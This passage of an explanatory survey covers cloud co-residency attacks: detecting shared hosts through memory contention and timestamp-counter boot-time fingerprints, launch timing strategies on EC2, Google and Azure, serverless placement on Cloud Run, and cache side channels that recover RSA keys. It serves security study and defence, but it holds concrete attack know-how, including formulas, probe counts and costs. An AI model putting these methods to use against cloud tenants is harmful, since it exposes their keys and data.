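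It is unclear whether the largest clouds throttle split locks on their hosts. AWS's fairly detailed description of its side-channel protections covers cores and caches but does not mention bus locks. Google's guide covers only the customer's side. Tools for throttling split locks were available by 2026, and a provider that used them would largely defeat the 2015 test.

*SBA* (2026) describes another way to slow down a neighbour's memory, which is to flood a single memory bank, one of the many sections of a memory chip, with requests. These pile up in the memory controller until requests for other banks have to wait as well. The attack needs no special privileges, and it works between VMs on separate cores even when the provider partitions the cache and regulates memory bandwidth. The paper presents it as a way to degrade a victim's performance, but the same technique could probably reveal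 co-residency too, because a contention test needs only a slowdown that the other VM can measure.

### Identifying a host by its boot time

A contention test requires both VMs to be running at the same time, so it cannot show that today's instance is on the host that another instance used yesterday. A tester needs a host fingerprint for that, which is a value that programs on the host can read and that differs between hosts.

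Older container platforms exposed such values. Containers, unlike VMs, usually share one operating system, and Varadarajan and colleagues could recognise a shared host on the hosting platform Heroku from its public address and interrupt counts. Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform, runs containers by default inside gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and conceals details such as how long the host has been running.

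Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, found that a program could get around gVisor by asking the processor directly. An ordinary program can read the timestamp counter (TSC), a register that starts at zero when the host boots and then counts up at a fixed rate. The host's boot time follows from one reading:

boot time = current time − TSC value / TSC frequency

Suppose the counter runs at 2 GHz, or two billion ticks a second, and reads 1,728 trillion. Dividing gives 864,000 seconds, so the host booted ten days ago. Hosts restart at different times because of maintenance, breakdowns and power saving, so the boot time and processor model together identify a host almost uniquely.

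Two programs on the same host will calculate slightly different boot times, because neither can read the counter and the clock at exactly the same instant. Rounding the boot times removes these differences, but rounding too finely gives the same host several fingerprints, while rounding too coarsely gives hosts that booted at about the same time the same one. Zhao and colleagues found that rounding to between a tenth of a second and one second worked best.

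They tested this by running 800 containers at once in each of three American data centres, on five occasions. They scored the fingerprints with the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which is the geometric mean of precision (the share of pairs with matching fingerprints that were on the same host) and recall (the share of pairs on the same host whose fingerprints matched). A perfect score is 1. The average score was 0.9999, and 14 of the 15 experiments had no errors.

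The frequency causes a slower problem. Cloud Run did not report the counter's frequency, so the researchers took it from the name of the processor model, such as "2.00GHz". The true frequency differs a little from this label, which makes the calculated boot time drift:

drift = time between readings × frequency error / labelled frequency

An error of 10 kHz on a 2 GHz processor shifts the boot time by about 0.43 seconds a day. After a little over two days, the shift reaches a full second, so the rounded fingerprint must have changed. Zhao and colleagues took hourly readings for a week and found that the drift was almost perfectly steady. They estimated that 10% of fingerprints would expire within about two days.

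Measuring the frequency directly would avoid the drift, and this worked well on most hosts. But on 58 of the 586 hosts examined, repeated measurements varied so much that two containers on the same host could calculate different boot times. The drifting fingerprint is easier to work with, even though it expires after a few days, because direct measurement fails unpredictably on a tenth of the hosts.

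Attackers can use fingerprints to study where their own containers are placed and to count how many different hosts they have reached. They can't use a fingerprint to check whether they share a host with a particular victim, because reading the victim's fingerprint means running code inside the victim's container. But if they have found a victim by other means, they can record the host's fingerprint and look for it in a later attack.

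Shao and colleagues used the boot-time method to study Microsoft's serverless platform, Azure Functions, using their own accounts as both attacker and victim. They treated matching fingerprints as proof of co-residency, and their functions only read the counter. Their results therefore depend on the method identifying hosts as reliably on Azure as on Cloud Run. This is plausible, but a contention test on some of the matches would have strengthened the evidence.

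### Fingerprinting from inside a VM

Cloud Run also offers an environment that runs each container in a lightweight VM. There, the hypervisor subtracts the counter's value at the VM's launch from every later reading, a technique Intel calls TSC offsetting. Readings inside the VM start from zero when the VM boots, so the formula no longer gives the host's boot time.

Offsetting changes the counter's value but not its speed. Linux measures the true frequency of the host's counter each time the host boots, and KVM passes the result to the VMs so they can keep accurate time. Since the true frequency varies slightly between processors, Zhao and colleagues used it as a fingerprint.

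Matching VMs by frequency was much less accurate, with an index of 0.66. Linux records the frequency only to the nearest kilohertz, so on average two hosts shared each value, and only 48% of matching pairs were on the same host. But all VMs on one host receive the same value, so two VMs with different values must be on different hosts. An attacker could use the frequency to rule out most pairs with little effort, then apply a contention test to the rest.

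### Replacing pairs with groups

Without fingerprints, checking a large number of VMs means testing them in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of VMs. Forty VMs make 780 pairs. Varadarajan and colleagues sped this up by testing several pairs at once, with each VM in only one pair at a time, and then retesting any apparent match on its own. On one cloud, this cut the time per pair from 46.3 seconds to 2.4, so 780 pairs would take about half an hour instead of ten hours.

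Each of Zhao and colleagues' experiments used 800 containers, which made 319,600 pairs. Testing the pairs one after another would have taken 8.9 hours and cost about $645, even at a tenth of a second each. An existing shortcut tests all instances at once and discards any that detect no contention. It would have ruled out few containers here, because Cloud Run put several of a customer's containers on each host and almost all of them would have detected contention.

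Zhao and colleagues used the fingerprints to decide which containers to test together. All the containers in a test heavily used the processor's hardware random number generator. Other software rarely uses this generator, so background activity caused contention less than 1% of the time. A container counted as positive only if at least 30 of its 60 measurements showed contention.

A container that detects no contention does not share a host with any of the others in the test. If exactly three containers detect contention, they must all be on one host, because contention takes at least two containers and a third on a separate host would have detected none. If four detect it, they could all be on one host or be two pairs on different hosts. The researchers therefore tested at most three containers at a time, and joined larger groups by testing one container from each confirmed trio together.

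This step exposed any containers that had the same fingerprint but were on different hosts. To find containers that shared a host but had different fingerprints, the researchers took one container from each confirmed group and tested them together. If none detected contention, no host had been counted twice. With accurate fingerprints, the number of tests grows roughly with the number of hosts rather than the number of container pairs. Checking all 800 containers took one to two minutes and cost between $1 and $3.

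### Hiding the timestamp counter

For VMs, a provider can easily defeat both kinds of fingerprint. TSC offsetting already hides the host's boot time. Modern Intel and AMD processors also support TSC scaling, which can make the counter appear to run at the same frequency in VMs on different hosts. Chip makers developed both features mainly so that providers could move a running VM to another host without disrupting its clock.

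Containers that run directly on the host's operating system can't use these features. The host can instead trap attempts to read the counter, which means blocking each one and answering it itself. Trapping slows every reading, which matters to databases, financial systems and other software that checks the time constantly. To illustrate the effect of slower readings, Zhao and colleagues cite a report that the database Cassandra's write delay on EC2 fell by 43% after it switched to the TSC from a clock that required a call to the operating system.

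Of these defences, Zhao and colleagues found only offsetting in use on Cloud Run, and only in the VM-based environment. They reported their findings to Google in August 2023. Google classed the findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team, but the paper does not mention any technical change.

In experiments published in December 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Azure Functions still exposed a usable counter. Microsoft did not class their findings as a vulnerability, saying it already had defences against side channels. Shao and colleagues replied that those defences do not address how the scheduler places customers' functions.

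## Launching a virtual machine beside a chosen target

An attacker who knows a target's zone and instance type and has a working co-residency test must still launch enough instances to land one on the target's host. Ristenpart and colleagues tried two launch strategies on EC2 in 2008. In the first, they launched instances for weeks and counted how many existing web servers they shared a host with. In the second, they launched small batches a few minutes after a particular victim had started. The second strategy worked far better against a single target.

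### Brute force

For the long test, the researchers targeted the 1,686 public web servers that their map identified as small instances in Zone 3. Over 18 days, starting on 23 October 2008, they launched 1,785 small instances of their own in that zone, mostly in batches of 20. Each new instance checked whether it shared a host with any of the targets.

The probes landed beside 141 of the 1,686 targets, or 8.4%. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted a target only if it was still serving web pages when the probe found it.

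Those 1,785 probes reached only 78 different hosts, an average of 23 launches per host. The first 510 probes landed beside 90% of the 141 servers, and the next 1,275 added about 14. An attacker willing to accept any of a thousand web shops could therefore have stopped after a few hundred launches, while continuing would have gained almost nothing for an attacker whose target was on some other host.

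### Why new instances landed together

The probes kept returning to the same hosts because of placement locality, which Ristenpart and colleagues saw in two forms. If they shut down one instance and then launched another, EC2 often put the new one on the same host (sequential locality). If two accounts launched instances at about the same time, the instances often shared a host (parallel locality). EC2 never put two running instances from the same account on one host, so 20 probes from one account always covered 20 hosts.

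Varadarajan and colleagues point out that ordinary engineering goals would produce both patterns. A provider that wants to use its servers fully may pack new VMs together, so customers who launch at the same time end up sharing a host. A provider that wants VMs to start quickly may choose the host that last ran the same disk image, because that host may still have a copy on its local disk.

EC2 also seemed more likely to place new instances on emptier hosts. In a separate experiment, the 2008 team counted the public web servers that shared a host with each of its own victims. Victims that later shared a host with a probe averaged 1.2 such neighbours, and victims that the probes missed averaged 1.7. The count is only a loose measure of how full a host was, since most instances do not run a public website, but the difference is consistent with a provider that spreads load across its machines.

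Sequential locality hinders brute-force attacks because EC2 places an attacker's new probe instances on hosts that earlier probes already used. Parallel locality helps an attacker who can launch instances around the same time as the victim, because EC2 is then likely to place both on hosts from the same small set.

### Launching soon after the victim

Ristenpart and colleagues launched a single victim virtual machine in Zone 1 and, within five minutes, 20 probes from another account. They ran ten trials around midday, ten in the afternoon and ten at night. In each set, at least one probe landed on the victim's physical machine in four of the ten trials. The success rate did not noticeably depend on which of two accounts had launched the victim. At ten cents an hour per probe, a batch of 20 cost $2.

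Larger groups of victims gave similar results. When the team launched 20 victims at once and then 20 probes (19 in one case), the probes shared physical machines with seven victims in Zone 1 and eight in each of the other two zones.

To estimate how much of the 40% came from timing, suppose EC2 had placed every new small instance at random on one of the 78 hosts that the brute-force probes reached. Twenty probes on 20 different hosts would then find a new victim 20/78, or 26%, of the time. A larger pool would lower the chance, so random placement across at least 78 hosts could achieve at most 26%.

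Even a pool of 78 hosts was small for Zone 3. A host could hold eight small instances, so the 1,686 targets there must have occupied at least 211 hosts. If EC2 had chosen at random among all of these, 20 probes would have found a victim at most 9.5% of the time. The small pool of hosts open to new instances therefore explains part of the attacker's success, and the short time between the two launches probably explains the rest.

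This comparison has two weaknesses. The 78 hosts were in Zone 3 and the 40% comes from Zone 1, although the team saw no meaningful difference between zones. The sample is also small. If the true chance were 26%, an attacker would still get 12 or more hits in 30 trials about 6% of the time.

The experiment on emptier hosts gives stronger evidence. In each of ten trials, the researchers launched 20 victims and then 20 probes. In total, 149 of the 200 victims shared a host with a probe, compared with about 51 expected from random placement on 78 hosts.

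### How long the opportunity lasted

An attacker could still land beside a victim about two days after the victim launched. The researchers started 40 victims on 36 hosts in Zone 3 and left them running. Every hour for about two days, apart from a ten-hour gap caused by a fault in their scripts, they launched 20 probes from a third account and shut them down after the test. The success rate of each batch stayed about the same. EC2 was apparently still assigning new customers to many of the same hosts as two days earlier.

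By the end, the probes had reached 24 of the 36 hosts. If each of the 40 or so batches had given an independent 10% chance of reaching each host, the researchers would have expected to miss fewer than one host. Some hosts must have been much harder to reach than others, so an attacker who missed with one batch could not assume that the next would also have a 40% chance of success.

The most likely explanation is that the hosts were full. A host running its maximum number of instances cannot accept another until one stops. An attacker can wait for that, but cannot force it by launching more probes.

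### Choosing the moment, or causing it

These placement techniques are of little use to an attacker who does not know when the victim launches. Ristenpart and colleagues argue that normal cloud use reveals this. Customers shut servers down when they do not need them and start them again later, so an attacker can watch a public server go offline and launch a batch of virtual machines when it returns.

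An attacker may even be able to trigger the launch. Many customers use autoscaling, which starts extra instances when demand rises, so an attacker could flood a website with requests to make it start new servers, then launch probes straight afterwards. The new instance may be just another copy of the web server, so this helps an attacker who wants something that every copy holds, such as the site's private encryption key. It would not necessarily bring the attacker closer to a database that has been running on another host for months.

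The researchers used free product demonstrations as a substitute for triggering another company's autoscaling, which they did not try. RightScale, which helped companies manage software on EC2, and rPath, which sold ready-made server software, both offered demonstrations that started a new EC2 instance on request. This let the researchers choose when a server launched in someone else's account.

On their first attempt with RightScale, the researchers placed an instance on the same host as the demonstration server in their second batch of 20. Another time, they launched two batches of 38 from two accounts, and in the second batch an instance from each account landed on the server's host. They also reached an rPath server's host with 40 instances. When they tried again with new rPath servers, several batches failed, and they suspected that the target was on a full host. These attempts are too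 few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the method worked against servers in accounts the researchers did not control.

### Three clouds in 2014 and 2015

Six years later, Varadarajan and colleagues tested launch strategies on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure. Between December 2014 and February 2015 they completed at least 190 runs on each cloud. In each run, they launched 10, 20 or 30 victim instances from one account and at least as many attacker instances from another, then tested every victim-attacker pair for co-residency. They mostly used small instances in one popular region per cloud, and the EC2 instances ran in virtual private clouds.

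A run counted as a success if at least one attacker VM shared a host with at least one victim VM. This is much easier than finding one particular server, which the 2008 team had tried to do.

The best delay between launching the victims and launching the attackers differed from cloud to cloud. On EC2, simultaneous launches in the main region never produced a shared host. When the researchers launched 20 attackers as soon as all 20 victims were running, 30% of runs succeeded. The success rate was 88% after a five-minute delay, 86% after an hour and 100% after four hours. The researchers call four hours the optimal delay, but most of these settings had only about nine runs, too few to rank the last three rates. EC2 seemed to place simultaneous requests on separate hosts, but that protection disappeared within minutes.

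On Google, co-residency was also more likely after an hour's delay than with simultaneous launches. On Azure, simultaneous launches worked better than delayed ones. When the researchers launched equal numbers of victims and attackers at the same time, 90% to 100% of runs succeeded, and in one run Azure put 16 of their VMs on a single host. The delays on Azure averaged about three hours, longer than planned, because testing took so long.

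Launching more attacker instances improved the odds on EC2 and Google. On Azure, with ten victims and a delay, launching ten was almost twice as likely to succeed as launching thirty. The researchers suspected that Azure grouped requests of similar size and sent each group to the same set of machines. If so, an attacker there would do better to match the size of the victim's request than to launch as many instances as possible.

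On EC2 and Google, attackers still landed beside victims after delays of 16 and 32 hours, and new co-resident pairs kept appearing. The researchers suggest that other customers' VMs had stopped in the meantime, freeing space on the victims' hosts. Time of day mattered a little. On EC2, 89% of runs succeeded when the attackers launched between 2 and 10 a.m. Pacific time, compared with 60% at night.

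Attackers achieved co-residency more easily in smaller regions. With 30 victims, 30 attackers and an hour's delay, the researchers found an average of 3.9 co-resident pairs in EC2's main eastern region and 8.3 in northern California. On Google's cloud, the averages were 3 in the central United States and 10 in western Europe. In both of the smaller regions, every run with an hour's delay produced at least one pair. Smaller regions presumably have fewer hosts to spread virtual machines across, so customers who choose them may be easier to find.

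### Comparing the clouds with random placement

To judge these results, Varadarajan and colleagues used the random-placement formula to calculate each strategy's expected success rate with 1,000 hosts. They divided the strategy's success rate on a real cloud by this figure and called the result the normalised success rate. Any value above 1 counts as a placement vulnerability.

In the best reported cases, ten attackers looking for any of ten victims succeeded every time, compared with 10% of the time under random placement, for a normalised rate of 10. This happened on Azure with almost simultaneous launches, and in the smaller EC2 and Google regions with a delay. However, the detailed Azure results include at least one run with no co-resident pair, so the rate there was probably nearer 90% than 100%. In the smaller regions, some settings had only three runs. Three successes in a row would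 happen only once in a thousand tries if the true chance were 10%, so three runs are enough to show that the clouds did worse than random placement, but not that the true chance was close to 100%.

The normalised rate also becomes less useful as the groups grow. Random placement gives 30 attackers a 60% chance of sharing a host with at least one of 30 victims, so the normalised rate cannot exceed 1.67 even if the attacker always succeeds. The number of co-resident pairs does not have this limit. Under random placement, the average number of pairs is the number of victims times the number of attackers, divided by the number of hosts. The table compares this with the averages measured in the main regions after an hour's delay.

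| Victims | Attackers | Random placement, 1,000 hosts | EC2 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 3.57 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 3.78 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.9 | 3.89 | 3.00 |

EC2 produced four to nine times as many co-resident pairs as random placement would have, and Google produced about two to five times as many. The real advantage was probably larger, because the estimate for random placement assumes 1,000 hosts, a deliberately low figure.

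The averages also let us estimate the risk to a single victim. On EC2, no host ever held more than two of the researchers' instances, so each pair involved a different victim. With 20 attackers and 20 victims, an average of 3.57 pairs means that each victim had about an 18% chance of sharing a host with an attacker. With 20 attackers and ten victims, the chance was 11%. Both figures are well above the 2% expected from random placement but far below the 86% of runs that counted as successes.

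### What an attempt cost

The attacker's bill depends on the number of instances, their hourly price and how long testing takes. The cheapest attempts used ten attacker instances on Google for 17 minutes and cost about $0.14. The most expensive used 30 on Azure for 4 hours and 25 minutes and cost about $8. EC2 charged for a full hour even if an instance ran for only a few minutes, so ten attacker instances there cost $0.26.

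These bills include time spent testing pairs within the same account. A real attacker could skip those tests, but testing a victim from outside might take longer.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked how much more an attacker would have to spend if placement were random. If a strategy succeeds with probability S against v victims on a real cloud, the number of random launches that gives the same chance among N hosts is

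ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − v/N)

The researchers calculated that an attacker would need 688 random launches to match their best strategies, which needed ten, and would spend about $114 more. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed success rate. The 688 launches correspond to a rate of 99.9%, which a few runs cannot establish, and a rate of exactly 100% would require infinitely many. At 90%, the formula gives 230 launches and the extra cost drops to about $12. The cost falls much faster than the number of launches because testing time also grows with the number of instances.

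A determined attacker could probably have paid either amount. But random placement would have made the attacker more conspicuous, because finding one neighbour would have meant launching hundreds of instances, which is unusual for a customer.

### A harder search in the same year

In August 2015, Xu and colleagues reported that launching a virtual machine at nearly the same time as the victim's helped attackers on EC2 much less than it had in 2008. They concluded that Amazon had changed its placement policy to make co-residency harder. Reaching a single target took 300 to 400 launches.

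Targets inside virtual private clouds were harder still to co-locate with. The researchers chose 40 of their own instances there, of various types and in various zones, and tried to place a probe on the same host as each one. They guessed the target's type and zone from network delays, launched probes with the same settings, and discarded any probe whose hop counts to a set of reference instances differed from the target's. They then discarded probes with too long a delay to the target and tested the rest with a covert channel.

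The attack reached 18 of the 40 targets. Some took more than 1,000 probes and many hours. The first filter removed 63.2% of the probes, and the second removed 97.9% of the rest. Of the probes that passed both, 17.6% shared a host with the target. Multiplying the fractions left after each step gives about one hit for every 735 probes.

The researchers missed 22 of the 40 targets, and wrong guesses explain only some of those failures. Their guesses about type and zone were right 78% of the time, so they would have tried the wrong hosts for about nine targets. The other missed targets may have been on full hosts, or the filters may have discarded some real neighbours.

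One of the 2015 studies describes success as cheap and almost certain, while the other describes it as slow and unreliable. Their results are easier to compare by the chance that 20 launches would reach one given victim. For Xu and colleagues, calculating this requires the rough assumption that each launch had the same independent chance of reaching the victim.

| Measurement on EC2 | Chance that 20 launches reach one given victim |
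|---|---|
| Ristenpart and colleagues, 2008 | 40% |
| Varadarajan and colleagues, main region, one hour after the victims | 11–18% |
| Xu and colleagues, 300 to 400 launches per target | 5–6% |
| Xu and colleagues, inside a virtual private cloud | about 3% |
| Random placement on 1,000 hosts | 2% |

Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from counting success differently. A real gap remains, though, and differences in instance type may explain part of it. Varadarajan and colleagues used one newer small type on EC2, while the other team mainly studied older types. Different types can run on different sets of hosts, and a smaller set is easier to search. Varadarajan's team also launched the victims itself, so it knew their type and zone. Virtual private clouds alone cannot explain the other study's low success rate, because both teams placed instances inside one.

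For a customer with one valuable server on EC2 in 2015, the results less favorable to attackers are probably the better guide. Even those results do not show that the cloud was safe, because 1,000 launches of a small EC2 instance cost $26 at the 2015 price of $0.026 an hour.

### Later measurements

In *Malicious Co-Residency on the Cloud* (2017), Atya, Qian and colleagues reported five months of experiments on EC2. They usually launched 20 attacker and 20 victim instances at a time, in three zones of a western US region. Their memory-bus test detected co-residency about 22,700 times among 108,000 VMs, or 21%. In more than 90% of those cases, the VMs also shared a processor, which matters for an attacker who plans to use its last-level cache.

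If 21% is the share of attacker instances that landed beside one of the 20 victims, each batch produced about four pairs, close to the 3.57 that Varadarajan's team had measured with the same numbers of instances. At that rate, nearly every batch would contain a hit. But Atya and colleagues also report that it took about two hours on average to reach a victim and confirm it from outside. That is enough time for five batches, since each took about 1.5 minutes to launch, 20 to observe and 2.5 to shut down. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the 21% is best treated as a rough figure.

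Experiments with fewer victims fit the earlier pattern better. With four victim instances instead of eight, the average search took about twice as long. If search time kept doubling each time the number of victims halved, finding a single victim would take roughly half a day.

These measurements of ordinary VMs date from 2008 to the mid-2010s, and a provider can change its placement algorithm without telling anyone. EC2's behaviour had already changed noticeably between 2008 and 2015. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of an attacker's chances in 2026. The recent attack by Hertogh and colleagues provides no newer figures because it skipped the placement step.

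### From a shared host to a stolen key

In 2015, a team at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) that included Mehmet Sinan Inci and Thomas Eisenbarth completed both steps of the attack on EC2, using its own instances as victims. WPI (2015) announced that its researchers were the first to obtain RSA keys from a VM in Amazon's public cloud. RSA is a widely used encryption method, and an attacker who has a server's private RSA key may be able to impersonate that server.

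In *Cache Attacks on the Cloud*, Eisenbarth, Irazoqui and colleagues (2016) launched 20 medium-sized EC2 instances from each of four accounts. As in 2008, EC2 never put two instances from the same account on one host. Across accounts, the team found seven pairs and one group of three sharing hosts. If one account's 20 instances were the victims, five of the other 60 shared a host with one of them.

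The team tested for co-residency through the last-level cache. When two VMs tried to fill the same part of the cache, each had less room there than expected. A match also meant that the attacker shared the cache it needed for the theft, which a match in a memory-bus test did not establish.

To steal the key, the attacker's VM filled a small part of the cache with its own data, waited briefly, and timed how long it took to read the data again. A slow read meant the victim had used that part of the cache and pushed the attacker's data out. The victim's encryption library, Libgcrypt 1.6.2, kept a table of precomputed numbers and looked up different entries depending on the bits of the key. The attacker could reconstruct most of the key by recording when the victim used each entry.

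Other activity on the host made the recordings noisy. The team watched 4,000 decryptions for each of 16 table entries, then aligned and averaged the useful recordings. The team corrected the remaining errors by checking candidate pieces of the private key against the victim's public key, and recovered the full 2,048-bit key.

The attack required outdated software. Libgcrypt 1.6.3, released in February 2015, had made the table lookups indistinguishable, and Eisenbarth and colleagues said that at least the major open-source encryption libraries were no longer vulnerable when fully patched. The experiment nevertheless answered the objection that co-residency on a real, noisy cloud was not enough to steal anything valuable. In 2016, *Co-location Detection on the Cloud*, by members of the same team, reported that attackers could still reach specific targets on EC2, Google and Azure.

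The WPI team also described an attack that avoids most of the difficulty of reaching a chosen victim. The attacker launches many instances, steals a key from any neighbour running vulnerable software, and then works out whose key it is. The team found more than 36,000 addresses in Amazon's South American region that accepted encrypted web connections, and the server at each address gives its public key to anyone who connects. Checking one noisy stolen key against the whole list would take at most about 30 hours on a single processor core.

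## Serverless platforms, where the provider picks the host

On a serverless platform, a customer uploads code and the provider decides when and where to run it. The customer still picks a region, but not a zone or kind of host, so an attacker can no longer copy the victim's settings as Ristenpart and colleagues did on EC2. The victim is also harder to locate, because a copy of its code may stay on a host for only a few minutes.

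Serverless platforms start more copies of a program when more requests arrive, and attackers can send as many requests as they like to their own programs. Researchers used this to get their code onto hundreds of hosts on Google Cloud Run and Microsoft's Azure Functions for less than $30.

### How a function gets a host

An application on a serverless platform consists of many small programs, called functions, that call one another over the network. One function might check passwords. According to Zhao and colleagues, when a request arrives and no running copy of the function is free, the scheduler typically starts a new copy, called an instance, in a container or a lightweight VM.

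Setting up an instance from scratch, called a cold start, is slow, so platforms keep each instance for a while after it answers a request. The idle instance gives up its processor time, and the customer pays little or nothing for it. It can answer another request at once, but if none comes, the platform eventually ends the instance and frees the space.

To place a new instance, a typical scheduler rules out the hosts that don't meet its requirements, scores the rest on factors such as how busy they are, and picks the host with the highest score. Providers can add other rules, such as keeping functions that often call each other on the same host to reduce network traffic, or spreading the copies of one function over several hosts so that a single failure does not stop them all.

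An attacker can't see the scheduler's scores or change its rules, but can change the demand it responds to. A burst of requests to the attacker's own function makes the platform start more attacker instances, and a burst to a victim's public website can also make it start more of the victim's. The attacker then has more victim instances to share a host with.

### Early tests on application platforms

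Heroku offers an older kind of service, called platform as a service, which runs a customer's whole application on hosts that Heroku chooses. Varadarajan and colleagues tested it in 2015 alongside the three large clouds. According to *Malicious Co-Residency in the Public Cloud Is a Real Threat*, a summary of the study by the data-centre company Data Foundry, they achieved co-residency in 6 of 10 attempts, at no cost. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

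Another team tested three application platforms between April and June 2016. Amazon Elastic Beanstalk gave each customer separate VMs, while IBM Bluemix and OpenShift used containers. The team launched one victim, then launched attacker instances one at a time until a memory-bus test showed that one shared the victim's host. This took only a few launches on Bluemix, sometimes just one, and never more than 100 on the other two platforms. These figures leave out the hardest cases, because the team discarded any trial that had not succeeded within 200 launches.

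On both container platforms, attackers reached the victim's host sooner if they ran the same type of application, such as Python against Python. On Elastic Beanstalk, application type made no clear difference. The researchers attribute this to containers of one type usually starting from the same disk image, whereas each VM needs its own. The attacks on Bluemix and OpenShift were free because the team could spread them over several unpaid accounts.

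### How Google Cloud Run chose its hosts

Google does not publish Cloud Run's scheduling rules. Zhao and colleagues worked them out by launching 800 instances at a time and recording which hosts they ran on, using the boot-time fingerprint to recognise hosts across launches. They ran most of these experiments in us-east1, Google's region in South Carolina.

The 800 instances from one launch ran on only 75 hosts, and most of those hosts held 10 or 11 of them. EC2 had almost never put two VMs from one account on the same host. But on Cloud Run, most of an attacker's instances were redundant, since one per host is enough to find out who else is on it. When the researchers stopped sending requests, Cloud Run kept all the idle instances for about two minutes, then ended them gradually, and almost none remained after 13 minutes.

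The researchers then tested whether later launches returned to the same hosts. They launched 800 instances six times, each time waiting until all the earlier instances had ended. Each launch used about as many hosts as the one before, and mostly the same hosts.

Cloud Run may have reused these hosts because they still held a copy of the program and could start it faster. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with a newly built program for each launch, so that no host could have a stored copy. The instances still went back to the same hosts, so Cloud Run seemed to choose hosts by account. Launches from two other accounts supported this, because each account had its own set of hosts, which Zhao and colleagues call its base hosts.

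Base hosts make a victim's location more predictable, but they also limit which hosts an attacker can reach. For a simple first attack, the researchers launched 4,800 instances from one account in each of three American regions and looked for instances belonging to two victim accounts. Four of the six combinations of region and victim account produced no shared hosts. In the other two, 81% and 100% of the victim's instances shared a host with an attacker instance. The attacker and victim accounts in those cases happened to have largely the same base hosts.

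Launching more instances would probably not have helped in the four failed cases, because Cloud Run would have put them on the same base hosts. With this method, success depends on which base hosts Google assigns to the attacker's account.

### How bursts of demand spread the attacker out

Cloud Run used additional hosts when the researchers launched the same program again before all its earlier instances had ended. After six such launches, the instances had occupied 264 hosts, about three times as many as in a single launch.

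If one program repeatedly needs hundreds of instances within about half an hour, Cloud Run seems to place some of the new ones outside the account's base hosts, on what Zhao and colleagues call helper hosts. They think a load balancer does this to reduce the load on the base hosts.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. The spreading stopped when launches were more than 30 minutes apart. It also stopped when each launch used a different program, so Cloud Run appeared to track recent demand for each program separately. With very short gaps between launches, the instances reached only 12 additional hosts, because Cloud Run could reuse idle instances it had not yet ended and had to start fewer new ones elsewhere.

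This load balancing helps ordinary customers by keeping their programs from crowding a few machines. It also removed the main obstacle to the attack, because an attacker could create demand to spread beyond the base hosts. Each program received a different but overlapping set of helper hosts, so an attacker with several programs could reach even more of the region.

The researchers repeated the attack on the same two victim accounts, using six programs and bursts of demand. The table shows average coverage for each victim in Cloud Run's default containers and in its VM-based environment.

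| Region | Hosts observed | Share of hosts the attacker reached | Coverage, default containers | Coverage, VM-based environment | Cost of the default attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 (South Carolina) | 474 | 59% | 97.7% and 99.7% | 87.3% and 88.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 (Iowa) | 1,702 | 53% | 61.3% and 90.0% | 40.7% and 75.3% | $23 |
| us-west1 (Oregon) | 199 | 82% | 100% and 100% | 96.0% and 97.3% | $27 |

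With the default containers, the attacker shared a host with at least one of the victim's instances every time, in all three regions. This is fairly easy when the victim has 100 instances, as in most of these tests. For a customer with only one or two instances, coverage is a better guide because it approximates the chance that an attacker reaches a particular instance. Even the lowest coverage for default containers, 61%, is well above the 40% that Ristenpart and colleagues achieved against a single new VM in 2008, and far above the 3% to 18% that researchers measured on EC2 in 2015.

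The attack was cheap because Cloud Run charged only for the time an instance was active. In Iowa, the attacker had instances on 904 hosts at once for about $23, or 2.5 cents per host.

Coverage barely changed whether the victim ran 20 instances or 200, or used small instances or large ones. The attacker also gained nothing by matching the victim's instance size, whereas matching the application type had helped on Bluemix and OpenShift.

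Iowa was the hardest region to attack, probably because it had by far the most hosts and a less predictable scheduler, which often sent a program to different hosts even after a long pause. The other eight American regions behaved much like South Carolina.

In South Carolina, the attacker reached 59% of the hosts but almost all of the victims' instances. If Cloud Run had spread the victims evenly over all 474 hosts, the attacker would have reached only about 59% of their instances. The helper hosts that Cloud Run gave the attacker therefore seem to have included a disproportionate number of other customers' base hosts.

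### Comparing Cloud Run with random placement

Cloud Run's scheduler let the attacker reach fewer hosts than random placement would have. The attacker's 4,800 instances reached 904 of Iowa's 1,702 hosts, whereas random placement would have put them on about 1,600, or 94%.

This attack exposed no placement vulnerability in Cloud Run by Varadarajan and colleagues' definition, because random placement would also have let the attacker reach at least one victim instance almost every time. But the definition suits attackers who launch a few dozen VMs among a thousand or more hosts. An attacker who launches thousands of containers in a region with a few hundred hosts will reach nearly everyone even under random placement.

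The number of hosts is therefore as important as the scheduler. The researchers estimated it by launching 24 programs from three accounts until new hosts became rare. Their totals cover only the hosts that ran Cloud Run, which are a small part of Google's hosts in each region, and an attacker does not have to search the rest.

### How far the Cloud Run results apply

The researchers measured coverage for only two victim accounts, both their own. In Iowa, coverage differed between the two by almost 30 percentage points, so other customers could have been noticeably safer or more exposed.

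Cloud providers also often restrict new accounts, for example to 10 instances per program, and raise the limit only after several months of steady use. Studies of VM placement usually assume that an attacker can use extra accounts, but new ones would be of little use for this attack until their limits rose.

Google passed the findings to its Trust & Safety team, which can look for suspicious accounts. An account that repeatedly starts thousands of containers and hardly uses them should stand out. Suspending it would stop that attacker but would not change where Cloud Run places containers. The experiments tested the 2023 scheduler, and Google can change the scheduler without telling customers.

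*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, a companion paper, completed the attack on Cloud Run. Once the attacker's container shared a host with a victim container that used an outdated encryption library, the attack recovered a median of 81% of the bits of the victim's secret nonces in an average of 19 seconds. A nonce is a number that a program uses once to create a digital signature, and an attacker who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private signing key.

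### Working out a scheduler's habits from outside

Zhao and colleagues designed their experiments around one platform. Shao and colleagues developed more general tests that need only an ordinary customer's access. The tests involve calling functions, recording which host each call runs on, and looking for five patterns. The table lists these patterns and whether researchers found them on the two commercial platforms.

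| Pattern | Google Cloud Run | Azure Functions |
|---|---|---|
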